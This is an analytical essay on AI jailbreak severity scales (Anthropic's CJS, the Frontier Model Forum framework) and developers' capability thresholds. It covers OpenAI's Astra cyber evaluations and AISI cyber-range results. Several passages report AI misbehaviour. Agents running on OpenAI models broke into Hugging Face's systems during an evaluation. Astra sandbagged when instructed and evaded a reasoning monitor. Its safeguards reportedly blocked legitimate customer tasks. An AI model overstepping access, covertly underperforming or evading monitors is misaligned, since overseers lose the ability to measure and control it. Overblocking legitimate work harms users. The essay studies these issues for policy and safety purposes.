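- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak. A public one gets the full rating. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, rates 0.

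The assessors add the four ratings, and the highest totals fall into CJS-4. If capability gain is zero, however, they stop scoring and classify the jailbreak as CJS-0, so a zero on this axis has the same effect as it would if the ratings were multiplied.

Because discoverability counts toward the total, a jailbreak can move up to CJS-4 without any change in what it does. Suppose each of the four axes runs from 0 to 4 and CJS-4 starts at an invented cut-off of 13. A jailbreak with the highest rating on the other three axes would total 12 while its discoverer kept it secret. If someone posted it online, the total would rise to 16 and the jailbreak would become a CJS-4. A jailbreak known only to a hostile intelligence service could also rate low on discoverability, even though a very capable attacker already had it.

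The total sets a floor. Assessors may raise the final level if they think the calculation understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

- The jailbreak produced something severe in its own right, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- Developers have no way to fix the jailbreak soon.
- The jailbreak becomes materially more dangerous in combination with other unfixed problems.

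Under this rule, a jailbreak could reach CJS-4 without any of the combinations of ratings that define it. A narrow and unreliable jailbreak might be rated CJS-4 because of one terrible discovery. The rule makes sense if the scale is used as an alarm, where missing a dangerous case is worse than overreacting to a mild one. But it makes the scale less useful for counting how often critical jailbreaks occur, because judgement can move cases into the upper levels but never out of them.

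### What the sum assumes

The ratings on each axis are ordinal, so the steps between them may not be equal, and a point of breadth may matter more than a point of discoverability. Adding the ratings gives every point the same weight.

The choice can change which of two jailbreaks ranks as more severe. The table below shows two invented jailbreaks, rated on only two axes. The last column replaces the ratings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, which keeps their order.

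| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Sum | Sum after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

B is worse than A on the original numbers, but the order reverses on the new ones. An ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer either set. Anthropic wants each CJS level to be several times more serious than the one before, so numbers that double might suit its purpose better.

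Adding the ratings can be defended by treating them as logarithms. Suppose each extra point, on any axis, makes a jailbreak three times as serious. A jailbreak with 2 points for capability gain and 1 for breadth would then be 3² × 3¹ = 3³ = 27 times as serious as one with no points, and the exponent is the sum of the points. This reading is consistent with Anthropic's description of the scale as "logarithmic in spirit". It is also consistent with the special rule for zero gain, because zero points on a logarithmic scale mean multiplying by 1, so a separate rule is needed to reduce the result to zero. However, Anthropic gives no measurements to show that a point is worth the same multiple on every axis.

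The objection is weakest for the highest possible score, because a jailbreak with the highest rating on all four axes comes first under any set of numbers that keeps the ratings in order. But the top band will probably also contain other combinations, and which ones depends on the numbers and the cut-off.

The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes a scoring method that uses expert comparisons instead of simple addition. The designers sorted about 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 sets, asked experts to compare the sets, and used the answers to rank them by severity. Experts also decided where each severity band should begin, so that the bands would match those of the previous version. The designers then spread the ranked sets across the scores available in each band. A score of 9.4 rather than 9.3 therefore means little more than that experts consider the flaw worse.

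Experts could order jailbreaks in the same way. Near the top of the ranking, they would often compare cases that nobody had seen, so their answers would partly be guesses. But because they would judge whole cases directly, nobody would need to assume that a point of breadth equals a point of discoverability.

### Whether CJS-4 is empty

Anthropic illustrates the scale with both historical and hypothetical examples. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives, as its example of CJS-4, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Mitchell doesn't name a model or say whether the prompt is real, so the example doesn't show that a CJS-4 case has been recorded.

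Anthropic's June announcement gave a different and clearly hypothetical example of the most severe class: a jailbreak that attackers are actively using to cause "a devastating impact on critical power grids or banking systems". Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of that severity. The example describes damage in progress, but none of the four axes in the July draft measures damage that has already happened. A jailbreak could therefore be rated CJS-4 before it had harmed anyone, and someone who knew only the June example would expect CJS-4 jailbreaks to be much rarer.

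The closest thing to evidence about real cases concerns universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 on 30 June 2026, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that one made GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, help with cyberattacks. It also reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

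Neither report establishes whether a CJS-4 has occurred. A universal jailbreak should rate high for breadth, but its capability gain depends on whether the model's help went beyond what attackers could already get elsewhere. An assessor would have to examine the model's output to judge that. The criminal cases show that attackers have used jailbreaks, but not how high those jailbreaks would rate.

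### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Capability gain measures uplift, so it depends on the tools attackers already have. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. In Anthropic's examples, a hypothetical AI model finds this real flaw after a jailbreak.

Two of the examples are set in December 2021, on the assumption that no other tool or model could find the flaw. The jailbreak gives attackers a capability they didn't have, so it gets a higher rating. In the third example, a present-day model finds the same flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

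With invented ratings, the 2021 jailbreak might get 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 3 for ease of weaponisation and 2 for discoverability, a total of 10. Today it gets 0 for capability gain, which ends the scoring, so the other three ratings no longer count even if they are unchanged.

This is compatible with the rule against lowering a level by judgement, because the assessors have done a new calculation with a different baseline rather than overruling the old one. Both results can be correct for their dates.

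A falling rating is good news in the Log4Shell example, because defenders now have the scanners and have had years to repair their software. A rating can also fall because a dangerous ability has spread. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examines GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI that can build complete software exploits on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model with this ability five months earlier and had restricted access to it. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

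Suppose a jailbreak gave attackers the same ability through a Claude model. Before GLM-5.3 was released, when attackers had no comparable model, the jailbreak's capability gain would have been large. After the release, the gain would be much smaller because attackers could use the Chinese model instead. Yet Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the capabilities available to malicious actors, although it can help defenders too. The jailbreak's rating would therefore fall even though AI-assisted attacks had become more dangerous.

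A CJS rating can help a developer decide whether a particular jailbreak needs an urgent fix, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous AI-assisted attacks have become in general. If a year passed without a new CJS-4, the reason might be that safeguards had improved, or that attackers had found other models that needed no clever jailbreak.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kumari, *Explained*). It is taking comments on the framework until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

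The framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Assessors rate a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four components, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes as follows:

| Component | Rating of 0 | Rating of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Attack capabilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
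| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works across at least two unrelated categories of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by people with a high degree of knowledge | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The forum groups the first two components as severity and the last two as likelihood, then combines them into a final rating from low to critical. This is clearer than Anthropic's draft, which has much the same four components but calls the whole result severity. A "critical" rating still combines severity and likelihood, so someone who wants to know only how bad a jailbreak could be can use the first two ratings instead of the final one.

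Capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the score. A jailbreak that barely improves on existing tools but is broad, easy to use and public might have ratings of 1, 3, 3 and 3, which add up to 10. Another jailbreak with ratings of 3, 3, 2 and 2 also totals 10, although it gives attackers far more capability. A ceiling based on capability gain could keep the first jailbreak in a lower band.

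A jailbreak rated 0 can still do harm. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps knock a website offline. Attackers can already buy that service on the black market, so the jailbreak adds nothing unless the resulting attack is better than the ones on sale. The developer should still deal with the jailbreak, but under its ordinary policies.

The meaning of a 0 will change as existing tools improve. A 3 is based on a comparison between the jailbroken model and a model with no safeguards, so it will probably come to mean more dangerous attacks as models become more capable. Two jailbreaks given the same rating two years apart could therefore differ greatly in the harm they make possible.

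A jailbreak can also get the maximum score for capability scope, a 3, by working for just two unrelated kinds of attack. One that works for every known kind can't score higher, even though breadth is what makes universal jailbreaks so worrying.

Tom's Hardware mentions no rating that the forum has reserved for jailbreaks nobody has yet seen, and none of the four descriptions of a 3 requires an unprecedented event. It is uncertain how often one jailbreak meets all four descriptions at once. The framework has 256 possible combinations of ratings, slightly fewer than the 270 sets that the CVSS experts ranked, so the forum could ask experts to rank all 256 before it settles the bands.

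Neither jailbreak scale has a component for what the model is connected to. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is very different from using the same jailbreak on a model with autonomous access to a company's live systems. CVSS base scores have a similar weakness because they leave out whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and how much the affected system matters to its owner. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA has replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a method that considers more context. A company that uses an AI model would likewise have to combine a jailbreak's rating with knowledge of its own systems.

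### Developers grading their own models

The companies behind both jailbreak scales sell the models that the scales will grade. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors running the scoring system for their own vulnerabilities, and would prefer an independent body to take over, ideally OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a rival scoring system. The article discloses that its writer is a founding member of that project, and so also has an interest in which system is adopted.

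The Fable 5 case shows Anthropic's conflict of interest. Its main defence in June was that weaker models could do the same things as the jailbroken Fable 5. A few days after publishing that defence, it released a draft scale on which scoring stops at CJS-0 if that argument is correct. In its report on GLM-5.3, Anthropic warned the public about a competitor's weak safeguards and also supplied evidence that would lower the rating of some future jailbreaks of Claude.

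Capability gain is still a reasonable measure, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools is less urgent than one that does. The rule against lowering a rating also works against Anthropic's interest in appearing safe. But the rule covers only the calculated level, so a developer that wanted a lower level could give capability gain a lower rating at the start.

Outsiders can check that rating by trying the same task on other models, if they know what the jailbroken model produced. Independent testers can also compare safeguards between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes running the same attacks under the same conditions on four frontier models. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models and none for the two strongest. Until then, developers had usually compared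 a new model's safeguards with those of its predecessor. The test counted jailbreaks without grading them on either scale, but its comparison didn't depend on the developers' own descriptions.

ARiES is harder for outsiders to check because its scores draw on account activity and internal intelligence that Anthropic holds, and the published data are anonymous. A researcher who thinks GTG-1002 should not have received the maximum score can't rescore the campaign from the same evidence.

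## Capability thresholds written before any model meets them

AI developers grade their own models as well as the people who misuse them. They grade the models against capability thresholds, which define the abilities that require stronger safeguards, and they write some of these thresholds years before they have a model close to meeting them.

### Working backwards from a harm

A developer with no model to examine can start from the harm it wants to prevent. Anthropic (2023) chose large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, uses almost the same figures for deaths and damage.

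OpenAI then looks for a way an AI model could lead to that harm and identifies the ability it would depend on. In cybersecurity, for example, a lone attacker might break into military or industrial systems. This would normally require rare experts who can find unknown flaws in well-defended software, so the threshold describes a model that can do their work.

Finally, OpenAI picks tests that stand in for the ability and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached the level. Setting the score is easier when people already have the ability. For a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, OpenAI set it at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves. OpenAI had no such reference point for a newer test of biological design. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it chose a preliminary score after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside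 experts.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. High is for abilities that significantly increase existing risks. Critical is for "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent", so it is almost by definition reserved for threats that have not yet been observed. The first version of the framework, from 2023, also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI removed because they did not affect its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review of the second version, argues that the lower levels help in comparing models. In April 2025 OpenAI believed that none of its models could yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, so both remaining levels were still empty in those areas.

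### AI Safety Level 4, from name to appendix

When Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in September 2023, it thought its models were at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little help beyond what a search engine could. ASL-3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above "not yet defined as it is too far from present systems", and promised to define ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3.

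Anthropic did have a tentative idea of where ASL-4 would begin for misuse. *Responsible Scaling: Comparing Government Guidance and Company Policy*, from the think tank IAPS, describes it as the point where the risk from AI misuse roughly equals the risk of misuse without AI. IAPS objected that the risk without AI is very uncertain and can change. As a hypothetical example, if that risk were 1% a year and a model added another 1%, the model would be at ASL-4. If the risk without AI then doubled for unrelated reasons, the same model would no longer qualify, although it would be just as dangerous. OpenAI avoids some of this problem in its High threshold for biology, which compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so later tools cannot change the baseline.

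The meaning of ASL-4 also changed before any model required it. In 2023 an ASL described a kind of model. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), an ASL Standard is a set of measures for training and deploying models safely, and separate thresholds determine when a model needs them. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It expected such models to need ASL-4 safeguards, but left most of their details for later.

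Two months later Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant weapons threshold, which concerned help for people with only basic technical training, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It did rule out the need for ASL-4.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Its main chapters cover industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and risk reports, and the notes on ASLs are in an appendix. Anthropic had issued three more versions by 26 May. As of October 2026, it had apparently never announced a model that required ASL-4 safeguards. Anyone who cited ASL-4 as an empty level would need to specify the version, because the term first referred to an undefined class of models, then to a partly written set of safeguards,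 and finally lost its central place in the policy.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cybersecurity

OpenAI wrote the criteria for its cyber capability levels before any of its models met them. A model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets (systems with extra protection against attack).

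A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

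Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says* quotes OpenAI as planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels" of cyber capability. In February 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High without claiming to have shown that it met the criteria.

An OpenAI model reached the next level, Critical, seven months later. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a then unreleased model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra was the first of its models to meet the threshold. The company began releasing Astra two days later.

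### The evidence about Astra

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working exploits. Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training, which makes the score weaker evidence of its ability. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

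Tests on real products came closer to the threshold's wording. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the product's source code and some standard tools, and supervised it without suggesting ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and escaped the browser's protections. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full administrative control in less than 12 hours.

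An outside company, Irregular, also tested Astra, which solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's successes used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI describes its own product tests in detail for only one browser and one operating system, and it is debatable whether these and Irregular's successes amount to the "many" hardened critical systems in the first condition. OpenAI withheld the products' names because the flaws might not have been fixed, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from judging how well protected the products were. OpenAI's framework allows a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and the designation is best understood as one. That judgment seems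 reasonable, since a test gives only a lower limit on what a model can do with better tools and more time.

### "Shown to be reached" and "cannot be ruled out"

OpenAI used two standards of proof for the same level, 25 days apart. It takes much less evidence to conclude that a level "cannot be ruled out" than that it has been "shown to be reached", so models are assigned to a level earlier under the first standard.

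A simple hypothetical threshold makes the gap measurable. Suppose a model reaches a level if it can break into at least half of all hardened targets of some kind, and testers try it on ten chosen at random. The middle column gives the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the model's true success rate.

| Successes out of 10 | Plausible true success rate | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% to 40% | Ruled out |
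| 4 | 17% to 69% | Neither shown nor ruled out |
| 9 | 60% to 98% | Shown to be reached |

Results from two to eight successes fall between the two standards. If a developer's models improved gradually, the precautionary rule would place a model in the level at two successes, while the stricter rule would place none there until one reached nine. Testing on 100 targets narrows the uncertain range to between 41 and 59 successes. More tests would help less with OpenAI's actual threshold, because it doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

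Astra's browser test is a real example of this problem. After 29 hours the model had a working attack, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some protections in the public version. At that point, OpenAI had not shown that Astra could defeat a hardened browser. It could hardly rule this out either, since the model had found unknown flaws on its own and might have got past the missing protections with more time. This result would not place Astra at the Critical level under the stricter rule, but it could be enough to do so under the precautionary rule.

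The experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. This removed the doubt about the missing protections but did not show that the ability extended to many systems. The experts contributed no technical ideas, so it is only a minor objection that giving the model a second, corrected task might count as human intervention.

Ruling a level out also assumes that the model did its best. A model that deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, could make a level look empty. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it sandbagged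 covertly. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they don't show that it sandbags of its own accord. But they do make a low score weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can more easily underperform on purpose than score above its ability.

The precautionary rule suits decisions about safeguards, since a developer that waits for firm proof may run a dangerous model for weeks before getting it. The rule is less suitable for a historical record, because Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex both received the safeguards of a higher level without proof that either had the ability described there. A record of first cases would need two dates, one for when a developer first couldn't rule out that a model had the ability and one for when a developer first showed that a model had it.

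Astra has both dates for cybersecurity. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology only as a precaution, because it passed the preset score on three of four tests and two of those three may now be too easy to be informative.

### What changed after the finding

On 7 August, OpenAI responded to the weaker finding by pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

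The formal designation mostly affected how OpenAI released Astra. The company at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, the model refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new safeguards could also mistakenly slow or stop ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

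It is hard to say how much of this the threshold caused. In July, during a cyber evaluation, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. The incident would have been a strong reason to tighten security even if OpenAI had never defined a Critical level.

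By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back to meet its safety standards.

### Thresholds that were still empty

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on 9 June 2026, Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed this threshold, but also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true if a model can give a capable group a lot of help without helping it create a new kind of weapon. It is hard to test whether a model can help create such a weapon, because nobody can responsibly build one to find out whether the model's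 design works.

OpenAI also had no model at its Critical level for biology when it released Astra on 3 September. The level applies to models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. Astra stayed below the preset score on all four current tests. Those tests measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability, such as predicting how harmless laboratory viruses will evolve, so they may miss a model that is dangerous in some other way.

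Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The cyber level in its September 2025 framework is based on uplift. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI's Critical level describes tasks that a model can complete on its own. A model that only advised human hackers could in principle reach Google's level without reaching OpenAI's. A model that broke into hardened systems by itself would meet OpenAI's criteria even if elite hackers could already do the same. Google would have to estimate how much harm that model added. Google's level is closer to what people care about, but OpenAI's is easier to test directly.

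Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level, and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is getting close. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains, so references to Google's levels should include both the type and the date.

### Whether an advance threshold binds its author

The main argument for writing thresholds early is that a company will set a stricter limit before it knows which product the limit will delay. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that perhaps the most notable part of its policy was its promise to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a level.

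Astra gives this argument some support. The criteria OpenAI applied in September 2026 match those it published in April 2025 almost word for word. OpenAI could have narrowed them when its new flagship model came close, but it accepted delays and announced that the model met them. But its commercial incentives were mixed, because calling a model the first to reach Critical also advertises how capable it is.

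OpenAI was less strict about what should follow. The 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, when Astra was already under suspicion, OpenAI was still only planning the update. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, connected the plan to Astra nearing the threshold. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, it named Astra Critical but announced no new version of the framework. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

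OpenAI can argue that the controls it introduced in August were the missing safeguards, and that it restarted the run only after putting new requirements in place. That may well satisfy the purpose of the rule. But the level had clear criteria for entry and only a placeholder for the required response, so the company was deciding during the delay what would be enough to end it. An advance commitment is supposed to prevent this.

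Anthropic also loosened its policy because of competition. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The 2023 promise was meant to withstand competition, but Anthropic's reason for the change is understandable. A careful developer that stops alone may leave the field to careless ones.

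OpenAI has said in advance that it may lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. Because these conditions are published, the exception is easier to check than a later rewrite of the requirements would be, although OpenAI still decides whether the conditions are met.

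The developer also controls the measurements. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject, with oversight from a board committee. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the second version an improvement but "underspecified", because it sets no standard for how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Two honest reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same safeguards were sufficient.

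Outside assessors can reduce this problem if they have enough access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The agreements also leave decisions about thresholds to OpenAI.

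Legal rules have started to apply to these documents as well. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework that explains how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. Under the California law, large developers can still change their thresholds, but they must publish and justify significant changes to their frameworks.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed thresholds that all developers would share, partly so that cautious companies would not fall behind. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας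 για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves enforcement unresolved, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

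## Evidence that an unobserved level could be reached

OpenAI could use tests to place Astra in its Critical level because that level describes what a model can do. A level defined by damage stays empty until the damage happens, so any earlier evidence that it could be reached has to come from tests, smaller incidents and an explanation of how an attack could cause that much damage.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

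*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), which CSET summarised for policymakers, separates plausibility, performance and observed use. It explains what evidence each one needs and what each leaves open.

To find out whether a harm is plausible, testers try to get the system to do the harmful task, or a harmless task close to it. A single success is enough. For example, if a system can design new but harmless chemicals, it is plausible that it could design harmful ones. A failure is harder to interpret, because the system might have succeeded with a better prompt or an extra tool. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, so that the harm also counts as plausible if the system nearly succeeds and later improvements could make it succeed.

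One success does not show that the system would be useful to an attacker. Evidence of performance covers how reliable, cheap and easy to use the system is, and whether it helps an attacker more than other tools do. In a 2023 exercise, MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise drew policymakers' attention, but it didn't test whether the chatbot was any better than a search engine. According to Goldstein and Sastry, later studies that made this kind of comparison had less clear results.

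Even if a system performs well, attackers may not use it, or may use it for something else. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that publishing encryption code would let the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

Evidence of observed use comes from AI companies that monitor their customers, from investigators and from incident databases. It is the most direct kind of evidence, but it is incomplete because in many incidents AI assistance leaves no trace in the data that defenders collect. The security company Sophos (2026) describes one unusual case in which the attackers' development software was left on a device it could examine.

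Observed misuse at a low level is also weak evidence that a higher level could be reached. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks reported to the NCSC since September 2026. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the agency received more such reports in November than in the previous six months combined. But the attackers exploited known weaknesses and gained no capability that ordinary attackers lacked. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, which could cause many more incidents at the lower levels without causing one at the top level.

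The framework covers only the likelihood of misuse and leaves severity to other research. A kind of attack could be plausible, effective and common without doing more than moderate damage. Someone defending a reserved level therefore has to show separately that the attack could cause enough harm to reach that level.

### Four grades of real-world evidence

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, searched for examples of AI use in each step of a cyberattack and gave the evidence one of four grades. Their grades divide the evidence differently from Goldstein and Sastry's framework:

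| Grade | Evidence found | Closest stage of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No demonstrated effect | None |
| 2 | Research papers only | Plausibility or performance |
| 3 | Research and a few early real-world cases | Observed use, still rare |
| 4 | Large-scale use in the real world | Observed use, common |

The four grades are better for showing how far a technique has spread, because they separate a few real cases from widespread use. But they are worse for judging research, because a crude demonstration and a careful comparison with existing tools both get grade 2.

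Guo and colleagues gave grade 4 to attacks on people, such as voice phishing and deepfake fraud, and grade 3 to most steps of an attack on a computer system. They described only early research in controlled settings on whole attacks carried out by AI. GTG-1002's espionage campaign has since made that last finding out of date.

A grade for a whole step can also hide a gap inside it. Guo and colleagues gave grade 3 to "command and control", the step in which attackers direct the machines they have broken into. They based the grade on the part with the strongest evidence, although they found most parts of the step only in research papers. This is reasonable in a survey of where AI is already in use, but it can mislead someone asking whether an attacker could complete every part.

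The final step, in which attackers steal data or do damage, received grade 4, higher than the earlier steps. Guo and colleagues attribute this to companies' attack reports, most of which describe the harm but leave out the procedure. A report that AI played a role in a damaging attack may therefore not show which parts the AI carried out.

### What AI models have done on cyber ranges

Most of the evidence about whole attacks comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a range called The Last Ones. It simulates an attack on a small company in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours.

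In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

The same model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises, which test skills separately. Completing a long attack is harder because errors accumulate. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps and could not retry, it would complete all of them about 19% of the time (0.95³²). This is only an illustration, since real models can retry and some steps are harder than others, but it shows why high scores on separate skills do not prove that a model can carry out a whole attack.

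In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it also finished Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate is 11% to 60% for three successes and 31% to 83% for six, so chance could explain the improvement on The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely.

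AISI published results for a much harder range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to the target. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC reviewed the design without finding a complete route, and that AISI had expected no public model to finish the range in 2026.

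Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted route to the target | Yes | No |
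| Automated defences | No | Yes, with some protections turned off |
| Security team that responds | No | No |
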